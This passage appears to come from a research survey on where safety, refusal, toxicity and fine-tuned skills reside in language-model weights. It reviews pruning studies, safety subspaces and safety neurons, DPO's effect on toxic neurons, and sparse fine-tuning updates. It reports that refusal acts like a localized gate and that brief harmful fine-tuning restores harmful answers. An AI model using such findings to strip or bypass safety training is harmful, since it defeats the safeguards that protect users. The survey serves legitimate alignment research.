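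Separability also depends on model size. Among the aligned Qwen2.5 models, the version with 1.5 billion weights showed no separation, since reducing harmful answers reduced accuracy proportionately. The 7-billion-weight version was separable, but with a significant loss of accuracy, and the two larger ones were the most separable. The models could still refuse in these tests, so the larger models' greater separability may partly reflect a better ability to fall back on refusal. With refusal suppressed, the largest model did slightly worse than the 14-billion-weight one on AdvBench and much worse on HEx-PHI, so there is no sign that the trend continues beyond 14 billion weights.

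### Sparse but not compact

To check whether the pruned weights also lie close together, Orgad and colleagues pruned only the already selected weights within a block of consecutive layers. They counted a block as successful if pruning its selected weights gave a HEx-PHI score, with refusal suppressed, within 0.05 of the score from pruning the whole set. They first tried each half of the model, then every block of half the model's length.

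| Model | All selected weights | First half only | Second half only | Best block of half the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Llama was the only model in which a block of half the layers reproduced the full effect. The researchers then searched that block for a quarter of the model's layers that would do the same, but the best result was 0.61, close to the unpruned model's 0.67. In the Qwen models, even half of the layers wasn't enough, so they did not test quarters. By the paper's standard of a quarter of the layers, harmful compliance is not localized in any of the three models.

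In the same kind of search, the weights controlling refusal could have their full effect from within five to seven consecutive layers, or 11–16% of each model. Refusal therefore seems to act like a gate at one point in the network, whereas producing harmful answers draws on weights across much of it.

The effects of pruning Qwen2.5-14B are also clearly non-additive. Pruning the selected weights in either half alone leaves harmful compliance high, at 0.63 or 0.70, but pruning them in both halves lowers it to 0.13. Each group of weights may compensate for the loss of the other, or the model may tolerate a certain amount of damage before harmful compliance drops.

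The search is limited because it tests only pieces of a set that the researchers had selected from the whole model, so each short block contains only a fraction of the selected weights. They did not select a new set of the same size from within eight layers. The results show that this set is not compact, but they don't rule out a compact set that the method missed.

### Explaining harm without producing it

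If pruning had erased what the model knows about dangerous subjects, it should also have made the model worse at discussing them. To test this, Orgad and colleagues asked the pruned models to decide whether requests were harmful and to explain why. At first the models mostly refused. Pruning raised the share of requests for an explanation that Llama declined from half to all, and the share that Qwen2.5-14B declined from 1% to 99%. The table shows the two models' results with refusal suppressed. Another language model graded the explanations from 1 to 5.

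| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognized | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

After pruning, both models could barely produce harmful answers, but they could still recognize most harmful requests from the same collection and explain what was wrong with them. So pruning removed much less knowledge than the drop in harmful answers might suggest. Harmful answers also returned after brief fine-tuning on harmful examples, which supports this conclusion.

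The separation is a matter of degree, however. Pruning the weights for harmful answers made Llama more likely to label requests harmful, and it mislabeled almost a third of the harmless ones. In Qwen, the same intervention lowered the grade for the quality of explanations by more than a point, to 3.9. When Orgad and colleagues instead pruned the weights behind Qwen's explanations directly, the grade was only slightly lower, at 3.7.

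In the reverse test, pruning the explanation weights did not stop Qwen from producing harmful answers. Its score under a jailbreak rose from 0.17 to 0.51, perhaps because some of those weights also support refusal. In Llama, the same procedure left TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged but made responses to harmful prompts largely incoherent, whether the prompt asked for an explanation or for the harmful answer.

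Recognizing harm was separable in Qwen but not in Llama. After pruning, Qwen could no longer identify harmful requests but still explained them well, though its average on the reasoning and language tests dropped from 66% to 51%. In Llama, every setting that damaged recognition also damaged factual accuracy and coherence. The lists of weights for the different abilities barely overlap, with Jaccard indices below 0.033. Yet pruning one list often affected another ability, so low overlap doesn't mean two abilities are independent.

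### A larger cut without gradients

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) also prune weights to reduce harmful answers, but they aim to build a safety tool that requires little compute. The name comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task by itself. They suggest that models also contain "unsafe tickets", sparse subnetworks responsible for harmful behavior. The paper appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a major conference on language processing.

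Their method needs no gradients. It scores a weight by multiplying its absolute value by the strength of the activations it receives while the model writes a response. It calculates this score once for unsafe responses and once for safe ones, then divides the first by the second. Suppose an input has an average strength of 3 during unsafe responses and 2 during safe ones. A weight of 0.1 on that input scores 0.3 and 0.2, for a ratio of 1.5. A weight of 0.8 on the same input scores 2.4 and 1.6, which is also a ratio of 1.5.

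As this example shows, the weight's own value cancels out of the ratio, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio therefore measures whether a weight's input is more active during unsafe responses, and it can hardly distinguish between weights that share an input. This makes it coarser than the signed score, which also depends on how each weight affects the answer.

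Si and colleagues prune one weight matrix at a time. At each step, they remove the top 10% of weights from the matrix that seems most involved in unsafe responses, and they stop after removing 3% of the model. That limit is at least 3,000 times the share that Orgad and colleagues prune. A more thorough version follows several sequences of cuts at once and keeps the most promising. Pruning step by step matters because removing 3% in a single pass cut the usefulness score of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 8.07 out of 10 to 2.70.

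With the more thorough search, the share of unsafe responses from this model fell from 22.8% to 1.17%, while its usefulness score fell only to 7.13. The success rates of four jailbreaks fell from 46–54% to 1–22%. In two larger Mistral models, the share of unsafe responses fell from 24.2% to 4.33% and from 15.8% to 3.83%. In all three models, the method pruned only the attention output matrices and the second MLP matrices, which add their results to the activations that later layers use.

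These reductions are useful for a method that takes less than an hour on the smallest model, but they are weak evidence that harmful compliance is localized in the weights. Si and colleagues attribute harmful behavior to the subnetworks they remove, yet they report no control that prunes random weights from the same matrices. They also didn't test the pruned models with refusal suppressed, even though refusals of harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2% after pruning. Refusals of harmless requests that merely look risky rose from 22.7% to 46.0%. The loss measurements are consistent with this shift toward refusal, as pruning made the first words of unsafe answers less probable and refusal phrases more probable.

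When Orgad and colleagues pruned a slightly later version of the same Mistral model, the pruning also seemed to work very well while the model could refuse, but it lost more than half of its effect once refusal was suppressed. Much of the improvement in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* may therefore come from a stronger tendency to refuse, with the model's ability to write harmful answers largely intact.

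Si and colleagues also pruned a version of Llama-3-8B whose safety training had been weakened by later fine-tuning. Unsafe responses fell from 20.2% to 3.67%, but refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 43.0% to 24.3%, so a general increase in refusals can't explain the drop in unsafe responses in this model. The usefulness score fell too, from 8.61 to 7.13, so the model may have given fewer harmful answers partly because it was less capable.

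## Whether safety training and toxicity have a place of their own

Researchers use pruning to look for the weights that a finished model relies on. They can also compare a model before and after safety training to see where the training made the difference. Such comparisons have led to two disputes, one about safety training in general and one about toxic language. In both, some researchers found the change in a small part of the network, while others found it spread over much of the network.

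### Directions in the weight changes

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions instead of individual weights. They subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its aligned version, then split each matrix of changes into rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. The *k* largest pieces give *k* directions, whose combinations form a subspace. Some proposed defenses treat this subspace as a "safety subspace" and use it to filter later changes to the model.

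If the subspace were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should act through it more than harmless fine-tuning does. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each aligned model once on 20,000 math problems and once on 4,000 harmful exchanges. They then kept only the part of each change that lies in the subspace:

projected change = U Uᵀ × (change from fine-tuning)

The columns of U are the *k* directions. For example, projecting the change (3, 4) onto the single direction (1, 0) gives (3, 0), which has 36% of the original squared length.

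They tested five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. The subspace held no larger a share of the harmful change than of the math change. Both shares grew in proportion to *k*, as they did for random directions. But the part inside the subspace affected behavior more than an equally large random part did. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of fine-tuning's effect remains when only a quarter of the directions are kept. "Math" is the gain in accuracy on GSM8K, and "harm" is the increase in a 1-to-5 harmfulness rating of answers to AdvBench requests.

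| Model | Math, largest directions | Math, random directions | Harm, largest directions | Harm, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In the two smallest models, the largest directions amplify math and harm to a similar degree. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a strong effect, whatever its purpose. The three larger models fit this conclusion less well. In Llama-2-7B, the largest directions carried more than three times as much of the harm as random ones, but only a third more of the math gain. The math figures are rough, because fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 7 to 11 points in the three larger models and the published accuracies are rounded to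 whole points.

Another test mixed harmful examples into the math data, at 20% of the total, and removed the part of the resulting change that lay in the subspace. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Removing the largest directions hurt math more than removing random ones, without reducing harm any faster, so this filter couldn't separate harmfulness from math ability.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the leading directions of different changes with each other, using the measure

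overlap = ‖QᵥᵀQ_w‖² / min(*k*ᵥ, *k*_w)

Here Qᵥ and Q_w hold the leading directions of the two changes, *k*ᵥ and *k*_w are the numbers of directions in each, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Two random sets of 100 directions in a 1,000-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.1.

The changes from math training and harmful fine-tuning overlapped the most. The changes from alignment and harmful fine-tuning never had the highest overlap in any layer of any model, even though alignment teaches refusal and harmful fine-tuning undoes it. The setup may partly explain this, since the math and harmful runs were both short and started from the same aligned model, whereas the developers' alignment training started from the base model.

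The overlap measure can also miss a narrow difference. Two sets of 100 directions that share 99 overlap by 0.99, yet the remaining direction could control refusal. The same limitation applies to another test, in which harmful and harmless prompts produced activations in overlapping subspaces. Ponkshe and colleagues cite work that stopped models from refusing by removing a single direction from their activations. Their own results are better evidence against a large safety subspace than against a small one.

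Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the alignment change doesn't reflect safety alone. To isolate safety, Ponkshe and colleagues trained two base models only on safe answers and found the same entanglement. This was the cleanest test, but the models had learned only a little safety. The training lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness rating from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for Meta's aligned version.

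The training method matters too. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a trainable low-rank matrix to them, to train models to refuse harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the score on MMLU's exam questions fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Training all the weights on the same data stopped almost every jailbreak but lowered the MMLU score to 9.3%, and models trained this way often refused harmless requests.

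Mou and colleagues report that the LoRA change is largely perpendicular to the main directions of the original weights. This is consistent with the findings of Ponkshe and colleagues, who compared safety training with later math training rather than with the original weights. Mou and colleagues' result suggests that the location of a safety change depends partly on how developers train the model, so safety changes may not all occur in the same place.

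### Safety neurons

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to hold conversations, then gave them safety training with direct preference optimization (DPO). They ranked individual MLP neurons by how much each neuron's activations on the same text differed before and after safety training.

They then tested whether copying those activations would make the earlier model safe. At every token, they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far, copied the activations of the top-ranked neurons into the earlier model, and used the earlier model to generate the next token. They report that copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons restored over 90% of the safety performance. Those neurons make up 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. The later version of the paper, *Towards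 Understanding Safety Alignment* (2025), still reports a share of about 5%.

Copying the activations reproduced most of the safety improvement, though not always more than 90% of it. On the main set of harmful prompts, Llama scored −2.4 before safety training and −11.8 after it, on an automatic scale where lower numbers mean safer answers. With the copied activations, the model from before safety training scored −12.0. Copying reproduced 97% of the improvement in Mistral and 81% in Gemma. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it reproduced between 71% and 82% in the three models.

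Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Five training runs with different random seeds produced lists of neurons that overlapped by more than 95%. So the ranking consistently picks out neurons that matter.

But 20,000 neurons are a small set only by some standards. In Llama-2-7B they hold about 246 million weights, or 3.6% of the model, thousands of times the share that Orgad and colleagues pruned to stop harmful compliance. The training method also limited where the change could be, because it only multiplied each MLP neuron's activation by a learned factor and so couldn't change the attention weights. Chen and colleagues say they don't know how ordinary training of all the weights would affect the result.

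Copied activations also reflect changes earlier in the network. A neuron in a late layer can rank high just because its input changed, even if its own learned factor didn't. So although copying these activations is enough to make the earlier model much safer, training may have had to change other neurons too.

The neurons are not specific to safety either. When Chen and colleagues used DPO to make the models more helpful instead, about 15,000 neurons were important for both goals. Copying the activations of those shared neurons from the helpful model into the safe model made the safe model more helpful and less safe in all three cases. These results agree with Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that safety training uses parts of the network that also serve other purposes.

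Other researchers report smaller sets. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put safety neurons at less than 1% of the model in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. *Who Transfers Safety?* describes a very small set that regulates safety across several languages.

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) checked whether each of four such methods finds the same region when given different harmful prompts. They ran each method on ten datasets and calculated the Jaccard index for all ten lists at once. For Zhao and colleagues' method, this overlap was between 0.48 and 0.62 in four models. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 after Li and colleagues removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They could not reproduce the claim, made for a fourth method, that safety is located in a particular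 band of layers.

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods fail to identify a stable safety region. However, the overlap across ten lists can be low even when the lists share most of their neurons. Suppose each list has 100 neurons, of which 70 are on every list and 30 are on no other. The overlap is then 70 shared neurons divided by 370 distinct neurons, or 0.19. The low scores show that the neurons identified as a safety region depend partly on the data used to find them, but a core of neurons could still be common to all the lists.

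### Toxic neurons

Toxic language is a narrower target than safety. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied it in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that recognizes toxic comments from the last layer's activations. The probe's weights define a direction for toxicity.

An active MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, to the model's activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. Lee and colleagues looked for neurons whose output vectors point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found several that promote swear words or insults. Subtracting one of these vectors at the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's replies to 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

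They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and nontoxic text, which lowered the score to 0.208. For each pair, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(β log [*p*(nontoxic) / *p*₀(nontoxic)] − β log [*p*(toxic) / *p*₀(toxic)])

where *p* is the probability under the current model, *p*₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model close to the original.

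DPO training barely changed any of the weights, including those of the toxic neurons, but the toxic neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues explain that many tiny changes in earlier layers add up to an offset that moves the activations away from the region where toxic neurons switch on. DPO therefore bypasses these neurons without removing them. When they multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, changing only 7,168 weights (0.002% of the model), toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level.

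In this explanation, the change to the weights is diffuse but takes effect through a few neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), including Lee, question whether the effect comes mainly through those neurons. They took four original models and set the activations of the toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO works mainly by lowering the activations of these neurons, this should reproduce most of its effect.

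Yang and colleagues defined toxic neurons in two ways. The narrow set includes only neurons whose output vectors clearly promote toxic words, and the wider set includes the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the probe. The table shows how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity each set reproduced.

| Model | Neurons in narrow set | Share of reduction, narrow set | Share of reduction, 256 neurons |
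|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 0.6% | 16.5% |

The toxic neurons account for the largest share of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, the only model that Lee and colleagues had studied. Even there, they explain only about a quarter of it, though that is a large effect for 256 neurons, which are 0.26% of the model's MLP neurons. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, because Llama and Mistral have the same number of MLP neurons but very different shares.

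These percentages also depend on the method. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an early version of the work, switched off the most toxic neurons and attributed 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to them. The next version, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (2024), measured changes along the probe's direction and put their share at 4.9%.

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron adds along the toxic direction by multiplying its activation by its alignment with that direction. If a neuron has an alignment of 0.5 and its activation falls from 0.40 to 0.38, its contribution falls by 0.01. The contribution of a neuron with an alignment of −0.5 also falls by 0.01 if its activation rises from −0.10 to −0.08. Neurons like the second are easy to overlook because they don't promote toxic words and are barely active.

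After DPO, between 52% and 58% of each model's neurons contributed less to toxicity, and most of the others contributed more. Copying the post-DPO activations of all the neurons that contributed less into the original model reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma. In the other two models, it reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because it left out the neurons that contributed more. The selection method partly guarantees this result, since Yang and colleagues chose neurons whose changes lowered toxicity, and these make up about half of all MLP neurons.

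A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no information from the DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues selected 55% of the neurons by their alignment with the probe and shifted each neuron's activation by 1% in the direction expected to reduce toxicity. This matched or exceeded DPO's reduction in all four models, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences became somewhat less accurate. Many tiny shifts can therefore be enough to reduce toxicity.

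### Shares, directions and coordinates

The small shares in the table are consistent with seven neurons being enough to restore toxicity. Suppose a model writes a toxic word whenever a signal exceeds 10, and the signal starts at 12, with 5 of it coming from a few toxic neurons. Training lowers their contribution by 0.3 and that of 10,000 other neurons by 0.0003 each, so the signal falls to 8.7. The toxic neurons account for only 9% of the drop. But deleting them from the original model would have prevented the word by lowering the signal to 7, and doubling their remaining contribution after training would bring the word back by raising the signal to 13.4.

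A threshold like this also makes shares of the effect hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that lowered toxicity into four groups and copied each group into Llama in turn, adding to those already copied. The groups added 3%, 9%, 29% and 44% of DPO's effect, although all four contribute about equally along the toxic direction. A group copied in first may look unimportant because the signal is still above the threshold. The toxic neurons' 3% share in Llama comes from copying them alone, so it could understate their role when the rest of the network has changed too.

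DPO's effect involves more than half the neurons, but one direction captures much of it. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer's activations achieved 50% to 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. That direction probably doesn't capture the whole effect. When Yang and colleagues described toxicity in GPT-2 medium with three directions instead of one, the same neuron could promote toxicity along one direction and reduce it along another.

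The choice between individual weights and directions matters in practice for safety training. Researchers tied refusal to about 3% of a model's weights in 2024, but freezing such weights during later fine-tuning did not reliably preserve refusal. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, suggest that individual weights are the wrong coordinates. They collect a layer's input activations while the model processes harmful requests and refusals, find the main directions of those activations, and rewrite the layer's weight matrix in terms of them, so that each new coordinate combines many of the original weights. They then use gradients to find the coordinates that matter most for refusal, freeze those, and train the rest.

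Kim and colleagues tested this on a safety-trained Llama-2-7B that they then fine-tuned for another task. The table shows the average harmfulness score under direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. A lower score is safer.

| What stays frozen during fine-tuning | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8 |
| 10% of the original weights | 34.0 |
| 30% of the original weights | 21.4 |
| 50% of the original weights | 18.4 |
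| 10% of the new coordinates | 14.7 |

Freezing a tenth of the new coordinates protected refusal better than freezing half of the original weights. Refusal in this model therefore depends on a smaller share of the new coordinates than of the original weights, though those coordinates may also support general ability.

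## How few weights fine-tuning needs to change

Fine-tuning usually changes nearly every weight in a model by a small amount, but a new behavior may need only some of those changes. To find out how many, researchers study the weight difference

Δ = fine-tuned weights − original weights

and look for a version of it that is mostly zeros and still produces the behavior. They can train the model so that Δ comes out sparse, select part of Δ after ordinary training, or throw most of it away at random.

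### Penalizing changes during training

Guo, Rush and Kim (2020), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, wanted to save storage. Someone who needs a model for 100 tasks can keep one copy of the original weights and 100 short lists of changes. Diff pruning minimizes

task loss(original weights + Δ) + λ‖Δ‖₀

where ‖Δ‖₀ is the number of changed weights and λ is the price of changing one. Gradient descent can't lower this count directly, because a change of any size counts as one. Guo and colleagues therefore multiply each change by a random switch with a value from 0 to 1, and train the probability that the switch is off along with the change itself. The penalty becomes the expected number of switches that are not off, which varies smoothly. After training, they keep the largest changes up to a fixed budget and train those a little longer.

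They tested the method on BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million weights, using GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The best version, which also has a switch for each whole weight matrix, changed 0.5% of the weights per task, or about 1.7 million. Its average score was 80.6, the same as for full fine-tuning. A simpler method fine-tunes all the weights, keeps the largest 0.5% of the changes and retrains those. It scored only 75.5, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

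### Selecting part of a finished change

The grafting method of Panigrahi and colleagues starts after ordinary fine-tuning and doesn't alter the values in Δ. It searches for a mask γ that solves

minimize task loss(original weights + γ ⊙ Δ), with ‖γ‖₀ ≤ s

where s is the number of changes it may keep. The search starts from the weights that changed most and temporarily allows mask values between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust them.

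In RoBERTa-base, a small Meta model, grafting fewer than 8,500 weights (0.01%) kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. This figure slightly overstates the method's success because it includes accuracy that guessing would achieve. On QNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence answers a question, accuracy was 88.0% after full fine-tuning and 84.7% with the graft. Guessing would score about 50%, so the graft kept 96% of the accuracy but 91% of the gain over guessing. The copied values come from the original fine-tuning, but the search uses task data to choose which ones to copy, and this may improve the fit.

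Whether a sparse graft exists depends partly on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. These models were trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as far as the others. Panigrahi and colleagues found no good sparse grafts in models trained with AdamW on a single task, unless training also penalized the sum of the absolute values of Δ. They found some in a model trained with AdamW on eight tasks at once, and each graft helped mainly with its own task and similar ones.

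He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, replace the fixed limit s with the kind of penalty that the Lasso uses:

minimize task loss(original weights + γ ⊙ Δ) + λ‖γ‖₁

They round the mask values to 0 or 1 at the end. Across 12 language tasks, 1% of the weights recovered 99% of the fine-tuned performance. Their goal was to combine several fine-tuned models into one, which works better when the masks don't overlap. Most pairs of masks had a Jaccard index below 0.05, though two random masks of this size would have an index of only 0.005. The masks for four sentiment tasks overlapped the most, and fine-tuning made almost identical changes to the weights they shared.

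### Discarding most of the change at random

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE ("drop and rescale"), which drops changes at random instead of searching for the important ones. It sets each entry of Δ to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). Dropping 90% of the changes hardly affected performance, and in a model with 70 billion weights, 99% could be dropped.

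The rescaling preserves the average effect. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs, and the change in each input's weight adds 0.001 to the neuron's output, for a total of 4.1. After DARE drops 99% of the changes, about 41 remain. Rescaling makes each of them add 0.1, so the total still averages 4.1, with a standard deviation of 0.64. If a single weight supplied the whole 4.1, DARE would remove the effect 99% of the time.

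DARE's success suggests that the effect of Δ is spread across many changes, so a random sample of them can replace the whole. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that random dropping is one of several ways to preserve performance. It proposes that an edit works if it is random with respect to each change's estimated effect on the loss, which is the change multiplied by the weight's gradient. All of this is consistent with the grafting results, because a well-chosen 0.01% of the changes can be enough even if many other selections would be too.

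DARE works only when the weight changes are small. Fine-tuning on example answers typically changed weights by less than 0.002. Further pretraining changed them by around 0.03, and DARE then failed.

### Reinforcement learning seems to change only some weights

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include preference methods such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed by more than 0.00001, compared with 6–15% after training on example answers. Δ was therefore sparse, but the changed weights were spread across almost every matrix, and the matrices of changes had nearly full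 rank.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training with all the other weights frozen. The resulting models did at least as well as the fully trained ones, and for DPO the average test score rose from 40.3 to 41.9. They also checked whether different runs change the same weights. The table shows the share of weights changed in one run that were also changed in the other, with two figures where the runs changed different numbers of weights.

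| What differed between the runs | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% and 67.1% | 14.6% and 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% and 33.2% | 23.0% and 12.9% |

They suggest that the pretrained model contains a subnetwork that is at least partly the same for different kinds of training. Whether this is true depends on why the other weights didn't change.

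### How much of the sparsity is rounding

These models store their weights in BF16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring BF16 values are 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than about 0.00006 disappears in rounding. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003. The stored value would change only after about 20 steps in the same direction.

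Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in float32, a more precise format, and got identical performance without the sparsity. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights have a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% look unchanged in BF16 after the step. Measurements on larger models are consistent with this. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that each step in training a 30-billion-weight model changed over 99% of the weights in the high-precision copy used for training, but under 1% in BF16. *AuroraRL* (2026) found that only 1.27% of one-step changes in an 8-billion-weight model survived rounding.

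Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that rounding makes the changes look sparser than they are, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation. Using a test for change that accounts for each weight's size, they found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data, also changed many of the same weights. In a middle layer, the average Jaccard index was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 by chance. The training software adds up small updates in float32, so they conclude that something must keep the updates small in the same places each time. They attribute this to the structure of the pretrained weights, which steers updates away from the main directions of each matrix.

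Weight size may explain much of the overlap more simply. BF16 values are closer together near zero, so the same change is more likely to show in a small weight than in a large one. Runs from the same model start with the same small weights. Suppose half the weights are small and each has a 66% chance of visibly changing in a run, while each of the others has a 7% chance. Each run then changes 36.5% of the weights, and two independent runs overlap by 60%. This is almost exactly the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues measured for different seeds, even though no weight in this example is more relevant to the task than any other.

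Zhu and colleagues also rotated some weight matrices without changing what the model computes, and the overlap disappeared. This fits their explanation, but a rotation also changes which weights are small. Even where runs change the same weights, they may change them differently. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the changes in different reinforcement learning models layer by layer and found that they did not follow shared directions, unlike changes from training on examples.

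The number of weights that change also depends on the optimizer. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with AdamW and with SGD. AdamW changed about 9% of the weights and SGD about 0.01%, but the average scores were nearly the same, at 55.6 and 55.8. They suggest that AdamW enlarges many tiny updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding. The number of weights that change is therefore a poor measure of how many need to change for the model to learn the new skill.

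A sparse change produced by rounding is still real. If the finished model runs in BF16, a weight that rounded back to its old value is unchanged, so the remaining changes are sufficient for the new behavior. But a weight may have changed because it was small enough for its update not to be rounded away, rather than because it had any special connection to the behavior.

### Randomly chosen weights can be enough

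A direct way to test whether particular weights matter is to train a random subset and freeze the rest. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that this can match the accuracy of full fine-tuning. For one model tested, average accuracy on 11 tasks was 62.1% with a random 0.1% of the weights trained, 60.6% with 0.01%, and 57.0% with 0.001%.

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, did the same for reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They drew 20 random sets, each with 1% of the weights, and trained one set at a time. Nearly all the sets gave results as good as or better than full training on math problems and a sorting task, though any two sets barely overlapped (a Jaccard index of about 0.005). Training the random sets also worked better than training only the first or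 last layer. Smaller random sets worked about as well down to 0.05% of the weights, but performance dropped sharply at 0.01%. Training so few weights required learning rates at least 100 times higher than usual, and runs collapsed more often.

A small linear model shows how this is possible. It has four inputs, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose fine-tuning should raise the output by 1 for the input (1, 1, 2, 3) and leave it unchanged for (1, 2, 1, 1). Changing one weight can't do this, because it would affect both outputs. But changing the first two weights by 2 and −1 works exactly, and so does changing the last two by −1 and 1:

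Δ = (2, −1, 0, 0) or Δ = (0, 0, −1, 1)

The two solutions have no weights in common, and any of the six pairs of weights would work with suitable values. With 1,000 weights and 10 data points, almost any 10 weights would be enough, which allows about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. The data don't determine which set the new behavior belongs in. Solutions that fit the same data can still differ on other inputs. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first of the two solutions above raises the output by 2 and the second leaves it unchanged.

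If gradient descent trains all four weights, starting from no change, it reaches another solution, approximately (−0.02, −0.22, 0.15, 0.32). Applying only the last two changes to the original model changes the outputs by 1.24 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0. So a set of weights that is sufficient when trained on its own may still fail as a graft, and a successful graft may be one of several that would work.

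Adewuyi and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They estimate that in the 0.5-billion-weight model, only about 44 directions of weight change have much effect on the model's answers during training. Each direction involves many weights, so changing a large enough random set of weights can produce roughly the right movement along all 44. This explains the results only partly, because performance had already dropped sharply with about 49,000 trainable weights, far more than 44.

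The number of trained parameters can be even smaller if each one affects many weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers in an adapter for a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion weights. The model then solved 91% of the GSM8K word problems. Training on example answers needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. The 13 numbers are not weights of the original model, but they control a low-rank change to it. They can't contain the skill of solving math problems. Bair and colleagues measured 82.6% on the same test for a Qwen2.5 model of about this size before removing any heads, so the adapter probably improves the use of an ability the model already had. Similarly, when a tiny adapter makes a model broadly misaligned, we can't infer from the adapter's size how many weights the misaligned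 behavior relies on.

### Behavior learned in pretraining

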